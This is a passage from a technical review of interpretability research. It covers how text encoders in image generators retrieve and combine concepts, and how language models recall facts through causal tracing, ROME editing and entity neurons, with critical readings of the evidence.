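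$$e_{\text{rare},k} - e_{\text{familiar},1} = \underbrace{(e_{\text{familiar},k} - e_{\text{familiar},1})}_{\text{cost of splitting}} + \underbrace{(e_{\text{rare},k} - e_{\text{familiar},k})}_{\text{effect of rarity}}.$$

Suppose the whole word "chicken" first gives a correct picture at layer 8, "chicken" split into three pieces at layer 11, and a rare animal with a three-piece name at layer 20. Splitting would account for three of the twelve layers between the common and rare animals, and rarity for the other nine. If the split word didn't give a correct picture until layer 19, the animal experiment would mostly measure how the encoder assembles names.

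The experiment would need pictures from every layer and several ways of splitting each word. Busigin and Pinter found that Llama 2 processes "ad" plus "vanced" almost exactly like "advanced", but with "advance" plus "d", it apparently processes the "d" as the start of a new word. Common words rarely appeared in pieces during the encoder's training, so splitting them artificially may exaggerate the disadvantage of split words.

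An easier check could use the existing pictures. Both lists probably include some names that are a single token and others that are split into several. "Herring" and "pike" are short, common words, while "dachshund" and "Komodo dragon" almost certainly need several tokens. Regressing emergence layer on the number of tokens and the logarithm of caption frequency would give a first estimate of each one's effect. The estimate would be imprecise because there are at most 47 animals and rare names tend to be long.

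Neither approach would show that the remaining effect of rarity comes from the text encoder. An image model trained on thousands of pictures of chickens may be able to draw one from the rough vectors from early layers, but need almost finished vectors to draw a gerenuk. Rare animals would then emerge late even if the encoder retrieved them as early as common ones.

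## How objects, colours and relations are combined

A prompt such as "a red dog and a white cat" is harder to depict than the name of one animal or celebrity because the model must also match each colour to the right animal. Even if the encoder retrieves all the relevant information about dogs, cats, red and white, the picture could still show a white dog. Psychologists call forming a new concept from existing ones conceptual combination. Toker and colleagues used the Diffusion Lens to look for the layers where this happens.

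### From a cow to a pink snail

The prompts used object categories from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, and became steadily more complex. For prompts with two coloured objects, judges answered six questions about each picture, asking whether each object appeared, whether each colour appeared, and whether each object had the colour given in the prompt. In DeepFloyd IF, longer descriptions needed more layers.

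| Prompt | Layers at which correct pictures emerge | Example | First fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 4 to 16 | "A cow" | Layer 8 |
| One coloured object | 16 to 20 | "A yellow dolphin" | Layer 16 |
| Two coloured objects | 20 to 24 | "A pink snail and an orange donut" | Layer 24 |

Some of this delay arises because a prompt with more parts has more ways to go wrong. Suppose that at some layer each object and each colour comes out right in 80% of pictures, independently of the others. A picture with two objects and two colours would then be entirely right only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). The curve for complex prompts would therefore lag behind the curve for simple ones even if the encoder did no combining.

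Toker and colleagues describe the text encoder's early layers as a "bag of concepts", in which each concept is present but not connected to the others. Some pictures support this description because they contain the right parts in the wrong arrangement. In one DeepFloyd example, pictures from the middle layers show a raccoon, a rocket, and the pink and blue from the prompt, but the rocket isn't blue until the final layer. Other pictures from early layers blend the two objects into one. Colours often appear before objects in DeepFloyd, while objects come first in Stable Diffusion.

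### A cake on a cloud

A similar test used 40 prompts that place one object "in" or "on" another. Each object usually appears at an early layer, and the correct relation emerges much later. As with the animals, part of that order is guaranteed, because an image can't show the relation without showing both objects.

The DeepFloyd pictures for "A cake on a cloud" are more informative than the averages. At layer 8, the cake has a cloud as decoration, and by layer 20 the clouds have become frosting. The cake sits on a cloud only at the final layer.

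Both nouns are therefore readable by layer 8, but at layer 20 the picture still has the relation backwards, with cloud on the cake. The image model was presumably trained on thousands of pictures of decorated cakes and hardly any of cakes in the sky. If it receives "cake" and "cloud" with no usable relation between them, a decorated cake is a likely result. Running "a cloud on a cake" as well would be an easy control. If layer 8 gives much the same picture for both prompts, the vectors at that layer contain no word order or relation that the image model can use. If the pictures differ, the encoder has already started to distinguish the two scenes, and the image model's bias toward decorated cakes is hiding this.

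Text encoders may start binding attributes to objects early, at least in CLIP. *TIE* (2026) treats attention in the first layer of CLIP's text encoder as a signal of how strongly the encoder binds an attribute to its object. A link that starts to form there could still take many more layers to show up in a generated image.

### Which noun appears first

Toker and colleagues also asked whether objects emerge in word order or in an order set by grammar. They parsed 63,000 COCO captions and kept those with two nouns, one of which depends grammatically on the other. In "a cat in a box", "box" depends on "cat", so the head noun, "cat", comes first. In "a kitchen table", the head noun, "table", comes second. They sampled 40 captions with the head noun first and 40 with it second, and recorded which object appeared at an earlier layer.

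| Text encoder | Position of the head noun | First noun appears earlier | Second noun appears earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | First | 50.8% | 33.9% |
| T5 | Second | 35.5% | 51.6% |
| CLIP | First | 58.4% | 23.8% |
| CLIP | Second | 54.9% | 27.9% |

In the remaining cases, the two objects appeared at the same sampled layer. With T5, the object named by the head noun tends to appear at an earlier layer, wherever that noun is in the caption, while with CLIP the object mentioned first tends to appear earlier, whatever its grammatical role.

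The CLIP result is firmer than the T5 result. The T5 percentages all fit a total of 124 pictures per group, which would be 31 captions with four seeds each, about what should remain of 40 captions after failures are removed. Four pictures of one caption aren't independent. If each caption counts as a single observation, which is the most cautious approach, the T5 gap of about 17 points is only about one standard error in each group. The CLIP gaps are larger, at 35 and 27 points.

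CLIP's causal mask may explain why it favours the first object mentioned. The mask lets information from the first noun reach the second noun's embedding but not the reverse, so the first object may be represented in more of the token embeddings. Nothing in T5's design favours the first word.

In 11.9% of the DeepFloyd cases, the object that appeared first disappeared at a later layer and the other replaced it. In the published examples of this "race", the lost object returns near the top of the encoder. The disappearance doesn't fit the simplest version of gradual retrieval, in which each layer adds to what the layers below retrieved and an object stays visible once it appears. The encoder may well have kept the lost object's concept throughout. If two concepts compete for the image model's attention, a small change in their relative strength could be enough to remove one from the picture.

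### When combination fails

Among failed prompts, the rate of correct pictures from earlier layers was 80% for those with one coloured object or one relation, but lower for those with two coloured objects.

The 80% suggests that the last few layers often spoil a combination that was already right, but luck could account for much of it. For DeepFloyd, six earlier layers were sampled with four seeds each, giving 24 earlier pictures per prompt. If each picture had a one in ten chance of being correct, at least one would be correct 92% of the time, or 47% of the time with the six pictures from a single seed. An image model can easily put a cat in a box by accident but is much less likely to draw a gerenuk that way, which may be why early successes are so rare for animals. A fairer measure would compare the success rate at the best earlier layer with the rate at the last layer, on a fresh set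 of seeds.

Toker and colleagues examined two-colour prompts whose final pictures were wrong at least 75% of the time and distinguished two kinds of failure.

In some failures, one object never gets the colour the prompt gives it. With "A black bird and a green bear", the bear is black at every layer examined, possibly because "black bear" is a common phrase and the word "black" elsewhere in the prompt biases the system towards it. Failures of this kind made up 40% of the total in DeepFloyd and 70% in Stable Diffusion.

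*Each object gets its colour, but the final picture doesn't contain both.* With "A green cat and a blue rocket", some middle layers produce a green cat and others a blue rocket, but the last layer fails to combine the two. This type of failure made up the remaining 60% in DeepFloyd and 30% in Stable Diffusion.

CLIP's larger share of never-coloured objects fits the view that it is poor at linking attributes to objects. But the two systems also have different image models, and we can't tell from a picture of a black bear whether the bias towards black came from the encoder or the image model.

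### Taking the rest of the prompt out of each word

All this evidence rests on the assumption that the encoder has to combine objects, colours and relations. Spingarn and colleagues tested that assumption in three newer systems (Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 Schnell and FLUX.2 Klein) by removing the combination from the encoder's output and checking whether the pictures got worse.

Their method replaces each row of the final table with an average. To get a row for "red" in "a red cube", they collect unrelated sentences that contain "red", run each through the text encoder, and average the final vectors of "red". For a token at position $i$ of the prompt,

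$$\bar{h}_i = \frac{1}{|S_i|}\sum_{s \in S_i} h^{L}(s),$$

where $S_i$ is the set of sentences and $h^{L}(s)$ is the token's final vector in sentence $s$. Whatever the encoder added about the cube is gone, because the other sentences are about other things. The rule for choosing $S_i$ determines what survives.

1. *Bag of tokens.* Any sentence containing the token will do. The average keeps only the token's own meaning. "Housework" and "workhouse" become indistinguishable, since both consist of "house" and "work".
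2. *Bag of words.* The token must be part of the same word. The "cu" of "cube" is averaged only over sentences about cubes, so the word survives as a unit.
3. *Bag of position-tagged words.* The token must be part of the same word and stand at the same position as in the prompt. The average then also keeps a trace of position, which the text encoders do record. Without it, "a white box on a black box" and "a black box on a white box" would give the image model the same set of rows.

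The sentences came mostly from two large caption collections. For tokens with fewer than ten examples, a language model wrote more.

A vision-language model, Gemma 3, then compared each picture with one made from the normal table for the same prompt. It could choose either picture or neither. The non-inferiority rate is the percentage of comparisons in which it did not choose the picture made from the normal table. The rates below are the sums of the published shares for the other two outcomes.

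| Image generator | Prompts | Tokens only | Whole words | Words and positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | DrawBench | 42.3% | 59.2% | 62.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | GenEval | 43.9% | 68.7% | 68.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | COCO | 46.4% | 50.0% | 70.5% |
| FLUX.1 Schnell | DrawBench | 39.2% | 41.4% | 55.9% |
| FLUX.1 Schnell | GenEval | 52.9% | 59.0% | 73.7% |
| FLUX.1 Schnell | COCO | 55.1% | 56.9% | 64.9% |
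| FLUX.2 Klein | DrawBench | 31.0% | 40.8% | 54.0% |
| FLUX.2 Klein | GenEval | 33.4% | 44.0% | 66.9% |
| FLUX.2 Klein | COCO | 43.0% | 56.8% | 66.5% |

The averaged table contains only words and positions. It still did at least as well as the normal one in 54% to 74% of comparisons on DrawBench and GenEval, two sets of prompts that test colours, counts, positions and combinations of objects. Spingarn and colleagues conclude that the image model does most of the linguistic decoding. As further evidence, they tracked the attention from the word "green" in a prompt about a green backpack and a yellow suitcase. This attention covered the whole picture at first and settled on the backpack as the image formed, although the averaged row for "green" contained nothing about a backpack.

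The results are impressive, but the paper's description of them as "on par" with those of the normal table is generous. The normal table had a non-inferiority rate of 72% to 97% in the same comparisons, and Gemma chose it more often than the averaged one for every system and every set of prompts. Gemma was also instructed to report no difference when both pictures were poor, so a shared failure counts in the averaged table's favour. In a check with 25 people, most comparisons on DrawBench and GenEval showed no significant advantage either way, though when people had a preference, it was more often for the normal table.

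GenEval's own scores avoid the problem of shared failures, because they mark each picture against its prompt. Stable Diffusion 3 fell only from 66.0 to 63.9 with the averaged table, and FLUX.1 went from 70.4 to 70.7. Those two systems really do seem to manage without the encoder's combinations on short prompts. FLUX.2 is a different matter:

| FLUX.2 Klein on GenEval | Normal table | Words and positions |
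|---|---|---|
| One object | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Two objects | 92.7 | 58.9 |
| Position | 62.4 | 55.8 |
| Colours attached to the right objects | 66.8 | 49.5 |
| Overall | 82.3 | 71.3 |

FLUX.2 had the best score of the three for attaching colours to objects, and it lost the most when context was removed. It is also the only one whose encoder is a large language model, Qwen3. Its image model may have learned to rely on combinations that Qwen3 supplies and the older encoders don't. On long, detailed prompts, all three systems depended more on context, and the non-inferiority rates fell to 47% for Stable Diffusion 3, 57% for FLUX.1 and 42% for FLUX.2.

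### What a single word's row contains

*Follow the Flow*, by Kaplan and colleagues, supports the same conclusion with images generated from isolated tokens. For the prompt "a green dog", an image generated from only the "dog" token's representation shows a dog with no sign of green.

To measure how often words absorb each other's content, researchers generated two pictures of each item, one from its rows in the encoding of the full prompt and one from the item encoded alone. If a second item from the prompt appeared only in the first picture, they counted this as information flow. They found it in 1,699 of 15,950 pairs (10.7%), mostly using FLUX.1 Schnell and its T5 encoder. Information flowed forwards and backwards in the sentence about equally often, as expected of an encoder without a causal mask. In SANA, whose encoder is the left-to-right language model Gemma, the rate was 17.5%.

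When information does flow between words, it can give a word the wrong meaning. In "bats fly around a baseball stadium", the row for "bats" yields baseball bats. Kaplan and colleagues collected 110 prompts in which one word pushes another towards the wrong meaning. In 93% of them, the misread word's own rows already produced the wrong thing, while the same word encoded with only its immediate modifiers produced the right one. When they put these clean rows into the full prompt, FLUX.1 Schnell's error rate fell from 94% to 14%. Less context from the encoder made the pictures more accurate for these prompts, which may help explain why Gemma sometimes chose pictures made from averaged words.

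The results of *Diffusion Lens* and *Follow the Flow* are hard to reconcile. In *Diffusion Lens*, coloured objects took shape between layers 16 and 24 of the T5 encoder, but in *Follow the Flow*, the finished row for "dog" contains no green and the row for "green" contains no dog. The encoder may still have been improving each word separately in those layers. A clearer "dog" and a clearer "green" would give the image model better parts to assemble, so the picture would come out right at a late layer even if the encoder never combined the two words.

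The isolation test may also miss some kinds of combination. Suppose the row for "dog" contains a tag meaning "take the colour from the word before". When every other row is blank, the tag has nothing to refer to, and the picture shows a plain dog. Positions have the same problem, since "to the left of the ball" makes no visible difference to a dog if there is no ball.

### What an image model learns to use

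T5's output does contain combinations of this kind. In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) trained small image models from scratch to draw two coloured shapes in one of eight arrangements, such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle". Some models received T5's vectors. Others received a fixed random vector for each token plus a code for its position, which gave them only the identity and order of the words.

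Both kinds learned the task. The models with random vectors had to combine the words on their own, and Wang and colleagues traced how they did it. One attention head read the relation word and marked the part of the canvas where an object should go, and a later head read the object's name and drew it there. Switching off the first head cut arrangement accuracy from 67% to 33%. Without the position code, models with random vectors got the arrangement right only about 21% of the time. They therefore needed word order, which agrees with the gain Spingarn and colleagues saw from adding positions.

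Blocking the relation words hardly affected the models with T5, by contrast, because T5 had already copied the relation into the rows for the shapes. To confirm this, Wang and his co-authors used a prompt that placed a circle to the lower left of a square. They subtracted the component for "lower left" from the row for "square" and added one for "lower right". The objects moved to match the new relation and kept their shapes and colours.

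An image model can thus combine objects, colours and relations itself, but may rely on the encoder if the encoder has already combined them. This reliance can make the image model more sensitive to wording. Inserting "the" before the second shape reduced the accuracy of the arrangement from 81% to 50% in the largest T5 model, whereas its counterpart with random vectors stayed at about 85%. These are toy models with three shapes and two colours. In PixArt-Sigma, a full-sized pretrained generator, the relation seemed to be present in both the relation word and the object words.

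Spingarn and colleagues cite this work to support their claim that the image model does the combining. The results from the random-vector models support this claim, but those from the T5 models are evidence against it.

### Objects that go missing

Systems also fail to combine objects when they leave one out. Kaplan and colleagues examined items missing from FLUX's pictures to test whether the encoder or the image model caused the omission. They fed each item's final encoder vectors to T5's own decoder and had it describe the item. The description was accurate in 67% of cases. For example, the vectors for "tuba" produced a description of a musical instrument played by blowing into a mouthpiece. In most cases, then, the encoder had evidently retrieved the concept but the image model had failed to draw it.

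Omission gets much worse as prompts name more objects. Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, found that FLUX.1-dev scored 0.81 on prompts with two objects and 0.18 on prompts with six. In the image model's early layers, a simple classifier did little better than chance at predicting from an object's text row whether the object was missing from the picture. By the middle layers, its accuracy was as high as 91%, because the row had picked up this information from the unfinished picture. Pushing the rows further in the direction that signals a missing object raised the six-object score to 0.40, with no change to the text encoder.

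### How far the objection reaches

The averaged tables challenge the need for combination in the encoder. They don't challenge the retrieval of concepts, although Spingarn and colleagues do not draw this distinction and it has to be inferred from their method. Think of a token's final vector in a sentence $s$ as two parts,

$$h^{L}(s) = c + d(s),$$

where $c$ is what the encoder supplies for the word in every sentence and $d(s)$ is what it adds because of the other words. Averaging over unrelated sentences makes $d(s)$ largely cancel and leaves $c$ intact. For "dik-dik", $c$ would include everything the encoder had retrieved about a small antelope by its last layer. The image model receives a finished dik-dik either way, so the comparison can't show whether the encoder retrieved it at one layer or over twenty. Spingarn and colleagues also left out DrawBench's rare words, which would have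 been the closest match to the unfamiliar animals.

The systems also use different image models. Stable Diffusion 3 and both FLUX models use transformers, while the two systems in the 2024 experiments use U-Nets, an older design that relies on convolutions. When Spingarn and colleagues gave the averaged table to Stable Diffusion 2.1, one of those two systems, the non-inferiority rate was 0.2%. They infer that U-Nets depend heavily on the encoder to interpret language. If so, the combinations the encoder forms matter a great deal in the system where Toker and colleagues observed them.

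However, the collapse is too complete to establish that. Stable Diffusion 2.1 ignored the prompts entirely, whereas a system that lacked only the combinations should still have produced a cow. The end-of-caption marker may explain this. Kaplan and colleagues found that in SDXL-Turbo, which also uses CLIP encoders, images generated from the marker's row alone matched the prompt 62% of the time, compared with 73% for the full table. More than half of the words and phrases had no token that could produce them. Averaging the marker over unrelated sentences would therefore remove all information about the prompt from it.

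A small experiment by Spingarn and colleagues avoids this problem by training a U-Net and a transformer on the same T5 vectors, with pictures of two coloured shapes side by side. With averaged words and positions, the transformer reached a non-inferiority rate of 68% and the U-Net 26%. The difference between the designs looks real, but the transformer's score is less impressive given that the only relations were "left of" and "right of". A model that drew both shapes correctly but ordered them at random would be right half the time.

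Averaging at earlier layers would separate retrieval from combination more directly. For "a yellow dolphin" in DeepFloyd, one could average each word's hidden states over unrelated sentences at layers 8, 12, 16 and so on, then generate an image from each layer's averages. If yellow dolphins still first appeared at layer 16, the delay would come from the separate words and have little to do with how the encoder combines them. If plain dolphins appeared but yellow ones never did, the image model would need something that the encoder adds from context. Repeating the test with random vectors for the other words would help rule out a general failure on averaged input.

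## The case for recall at particular layers in language models

Toker and colleagues contrast gradual retrieval with research on language models that generate text. Recall is easier to measure in these models than in image generators because a researcher can prompt for a fact, alter one part of the computation, and measure how much the probability of the right answer changes.

### An MLP as a set of memories

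Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that each MLP works like a list of memories. A memory consists of two vectors, a key and a value, each as long as the hidden state. The key matches some pattern in the incoming hidden state, and the value is what the MLP adds when that pattern is present. For the hidden state $x$ of one token,

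$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\,v_i,$$

where $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value of memory $i$, and $f$ in the simplest case turns negative numbers into zero. The number $f(x \cdot k_i)$, the memory coefficient, sets how much of each value goes into the sum.

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers and the MLP only three memories. With $x = (3, 1)$ and some invented patterns, the calculation is:

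| Pattern | Key | $x \cdot k$ | Coefficient | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names of antelopes | (1, 0) | 3 | 3 | (0, 2) | (0, 6) |
| Names of cities | (0, −2) | −2 | 0 | (5, 5) | (0, 0) |
| Small animals | (−1, 4) | 1 | 1 | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |

The contributions add up to (1, 5), which changes the hidden state from (3, 1) to (4, 6). The memory for cities adds nothing, although its value is the largest.

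To find out what real keys respond to, Geva and her co-authors took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 memories in each layer, and sampled ten keys per layer. For each key, they collected the 25 sentence openings with the highest coefficients and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every key. In layers 1 to 9, the openings mostly shared something superficial, such as the same last word. In layers 10 to 16, they more often shared a topic, such as television series, which is still less specific than a memory of one particular programme.

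A layer's output usually depends on many memories rather than one. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's memories, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-ranked word differed from the top-ranked word of every individual memory in it. Later layers then adjusted the result. Toker and colleagues treat the key-value account as the alternative to gradual retrieval, but Geva and colleagues themselves say the final prediction is built gradually, from the bottom up. Geva and colleagues expected their account to hold for encoders too, but left that for others to check.

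### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) made the strongest early case that recall happens at particular layers. They studied GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from OpenAI, using causal tracing, which compares three runs of the same prompt.

1. *Clean run.* The model receives "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save every hidden state.
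2. *Corrupted run.* They add random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens, here "The Space Needle", and let the model continue. It will probably now give a wrong answer.
3. *Restored run.* They repeat the corrupted run, but at one token and one layer they put back the hidden state from the clean run. The later layers then compute from this mixture as usual.

Let $P(o)$ be the probability of the right answer in the clean run, $P_*(o)$ its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,h}(o)$ its probability after restoring the hidden state $h$. Then

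$$\text{total effect} = P(o) - P_*(o), \qquad \text{indirect effect of } h = P_{*,h}(o) - P_*(o).$$

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example, in which noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, a total effect of 0.922. If restoring one hidden state raised the probability to 0.5, that state would have an indirect effect of 0.499, more than half of the total.

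Across 1,000 facts, Meng and his co-authors measured an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the hidden state of the last subject token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half. They also found large effects at the last token of the prompt in the top layers, as expected, because the model's answer is computed from that position. The new finding was the peak at the subject's name, well before the answer.

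When the researchers traced MLPs and attention separately, the MLPs had the larger effect at the last subject token, peaking at 6.6 points against 1.6 for attention. They then repeated the restoration while holding that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring a hidden state from a low layer now had little effect, because the MLPs above could no longer process it. Restoring one from a higher layer worked about as well as before, so the MLPs in between must be essential to the effect. Holding attention at its corrupted values produced no such difference between low and higher layers.

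Meng and colleagues hypothesized that middle-layer MLPs recall properties of the subject at its last token, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

This hypothesis is much more exact about the token than about the layer. It holds that the middle MLPs accumulate information collectively, with the further conjecture that any of them could hold any given fact. The method also makes the layer hard to locate precisely because, as Hase and colleagues explain, researchers in practice restore several adjacent layers at once. A peak "at layer 15" is therefore better read as a peak around layer 15.

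### Rewriting a fact in one layer

Tracing concerns retrieval. To test storage, Meng and his co-authors changed the weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, $W$, as a memory that returns a value when multiplied by a key. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they take a key $k_*$ that stands for the Space Needle, averaged over many short lead-in texts, and search for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris". They then change the matrix to

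$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}, \qquad \text{so that } \hat{W}k_* = v_*.$$

Here $C$ describes how keys usually vary, which helps keep other memories unchanged. $\Lambda$ is proportional to the difference between the new value and the one $W$ returned before.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" inserted 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The false answer became more probable than the true one in almost every case, and in 96.4% of cases when the prompt was rephrased. For similar subjects whose facts should not have changed, the true answer remained more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits at layer 18, close to the peak of the causal traces, carried over best to new wordings. The researchers took this agreement as confirmation that the facts were stored there.

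ROME's edits work in only one direction. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may still name it as the iconic landmark of Seattle, and changing that takes a second edit. ROME alters an association that starts from the subject's name, and a text encoder given "dik-dik" also has to start from the name.

### Edits succeed where tracing finds nothing

Tracing and editing agree on average over many facts. Hase and his co-authors checked whether they also agree for individual facts, using 652 that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completed correctly. Many traces peaked outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and its successor MEMIT make their edits. Some peaked in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. If an edit works by replacing what a layer stores, an edit at layer 6 should be most effective for facts that tracing places there.

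It doesn't. The correlation between the tracing effect at layer 6 and the success of an edit there was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Regressions over all the edited layers gave the same answer:

| Used to predict the success of a ROME edit | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer the edit changes | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

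ROME scored 99% at layer 6 and over 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was very little variation between facts for tracing to explain. But the result also held where scores had more room to vary. Hase and his co-authors tried four editing methods on five tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The clearest positive relation came from an artificial task that used the same noisy input as causal tracing, where tracing still added only about 3 points.

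An edit can succeed at a layer where tracing finds no sign of the fact. This is a serious problem for the claim about storage, because changing the weights had looked like the direct test of it. A successful edit shows that changing a layer can change the fact the model outputs, perhaps by overriding what other layers contribute. Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

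"Does Localization Inform Editing?" removes one argument for localised storage, but its result doesn't favour gradual retrieval over localised retrieval. The paper still treats causal tracing as informative about where hidden states carry a fact, and credits it with revealing the role of the last subject token. It concludes that tracing and editing answer different questions.

### Recall in stages

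This mismatch led Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) to study how a fact moves through a model, in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. For each of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, they used about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple".

Their main method was to stop the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens over a short run of layers. Blocking attention to the subject, "Beats Music", cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%, with the largest drops in the middle and upper layers. Blocking attention to the other words, which carry the relation "is owned by", cut it by 35% to 45%, at lower layers. The last token therefore receives information about the relation before information about the subject.

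By the time the model uses the subject's hidden state at the last token, that state contains far more than the subject's name. The researchers applied the logit lens to the last subject token and measured the share of the top 50 words that appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, which they call the attributes rate. For "Iron Man" at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the top words included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". The rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%, while an average of the starting vectors gave about 4% in GPT-2 XL and 12% in GPT-J.

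Most of this enrichment came from early MLPs. Zeroing the outputs of ten consecutive early MLPs at the last subject token reduced the rate at layer 40 by about 88%, while doing the same to attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%.

Attention then extracts the one attribute needed to complete the prompt. In 68.2% of prompts, at least one attention layer's contribution to the last token had the final answer as its top word, compared with 31.3% for MLPs. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's list. In 30% of these extractions in GPT-2 XL, and 39% in GPT-J, an attention head's own weights linked the subject to the answer, so some facts seem to be stored outside the MLPs.

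This account has definite stages, but the first is gradual. Several MLPs enrich the subject over many layers, and the attributes rate climbs throughout. This gradual enrichment is quite close to what Toker and colleagues describe, but the attributes rate counts related words without ordering them, so it can't show whether general facts come before specific ones. The rate also depends on the logit lens, which Geva and colleagues accept is only approximate in early layers. They doubt that this explains the whole rise, partly because the rate keeps increasing in the last few layers, where the lens is more reliable.

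The prompt "a photo of a dik-dik" is not a question about a single attribute, so a text encoder may need only the enrichment stage to process it. In that case, the Diffusion Lens images would show the part of recall that is also gradual in language models. The encoder would have no obvious counterpart to the sharper transition in language models, when attention extracts one answer.

### Entity cells

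A more extreme localisation would be a single neuron for each subject. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for such neurons, which they call entity cells. They ask whether a model builds an entity's meaning gradually over many layers or reaches it through compact access points. The title refers to an old idea in neuroscience that a single brain cell might respond only to a person's grandmother. In the key-value picture, an entity cell is one memory, a single key with its value.

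They searched seven language models for the cells of 200 popular entities, among them people, places and films. Their prompts had the form "The origin of Barack Obama" or "The role of Barack Obama", with the attribute varying and the entity fixed. At the last token of the name, they recorded every neuron's activation (the counterpart of the memory coefficient) and standardised it against 399 general prompts. Each neuron then received the score

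$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z},$$

where $z$ is the standardised activation, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron scores highly if it responds both strongly and consistently. The top scorer became the candidate cell for that entity.

In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba with 28 layers, 198 of the 200 candidates were in the first six layers. The score alone is weak evidence, however, because it was based on only two prompts per entity. A neuron with activations of 4.0 and 4.2 scores about 168, while a much more responsive one with activations of 6 and 10 scores 32. Among the model's roughly half a million neurons, some will be as consistent as the first by luck. The case therefore depends on the results of the researchers' interventions.

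To suppress a cell, they multiplied its activation by a negative number. With a multiplier of −3, the model's recall of facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123 on their scale, while recall about Donald Trump barely changed, at 0.996. In an automatic version of this test, 131 of the 200 cells had a selective effect. However, a negative multiplier reverses a cell's usual contribution rather than just removing it, which could disrupt recall even if the model could manage without the cell.

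In an injection test, they replaced the entity's name in a question with "X", gave that token the average hidden vector of all the entities, and activated one entity's cell at that token. They used the 109 questions about the 131 entities that the model had answered correctly with the name present, counting an answer as correct if its first token was among the five most probable. The model answered 63.3% of them correctly with the right cell active, and 1.8% with another entity's cell or none. Activating one cell nearly always worked as well as activating five.

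The injection result is striking because nothing in the prompt names the entity. But the researchers tried nine strengths for each entity, up to 200 times the cell's normal departure from the average, and reported the best result. They acknowledge that this may make the effect look stronger than it is. The experiment shows that strongly activating a cell can give access to an entity's facts, but not that the model ordinarily depends on that cell.

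The candidate neuron for Obama also stayed the same under most misspellings of his name, and the one for Paris stayed the same in several scripts, which suggests that these neurons do more than assemble tokens. But the published list has the same neuron for Troy and Helen of Troy, for Madrid and Atlético de Madrid, and for Japan and the Empire of Japan. Each pair ends in the same word, so some neurons may respond to a name that several entities share.

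Outside the Qwen family the evidence is much thinner:

| Model | Passed suppression, of 200 | Also passed injection | Share of all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 | 37.5% |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 11.5% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% |

The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B kept the same top cell for 190 entities, but the two models are closely related, so this isn't independent support. The newer Qwen3-8B gave weaker results. Yona and colleagues report mostly early candidates in all seven models, but describe the distributions in the four non-Qwen models as broader and deeper.

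Architecture may explain some of the variation. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early MLPs matter most for recall in GPT-type models, while in Qwen-type models the facts are concentrated more in attention. This seems to conflict with the finding that the clearest entity cells, which are MLP neurons, are in a Qwen model. Both results could hold if an early MLP neuron identifies the entity and attention supplies most of the facts.

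Yona and colleagues likewise describe the cells as controlling access to factual circuits that are themselves distributed. Retrieval could therefore be gradual even with an early access point. A text encoder might identify the dik-dik at layer 3 through a single neuron but need another fifteen layers to add the legs, snout and large eyes, and the Diffusion Lens would show only these gradual additions.

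All 200 entities were popular, so it is unclear whether a dik-dik would have a cell at all. Work on a different kind of model suggests that rarer knowledge may be easier to localise. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, studied two models that divide each MLP into 128 small blocks, called experts, and use eight of them for each token. They chose obscure questions that a model answered correctly in some languages and wrongly in others, and looked for experts that were more active when it answered correctly. Switching off about 20 of some 6,000 experts made the model fail on over 40% of the questions.

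Those experts can lie in many different layers, and the method excludes the first and last few, so it couldn't have found cells like Yona's. Bandarkar and colleagues argue that a fact the model recalls in some languages but not others is fragile enough to depend on a few components. They expect facts recalled in every language to be stored redundantly and to be much harder to locate.

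## The case for localised knowledge in the text encoder

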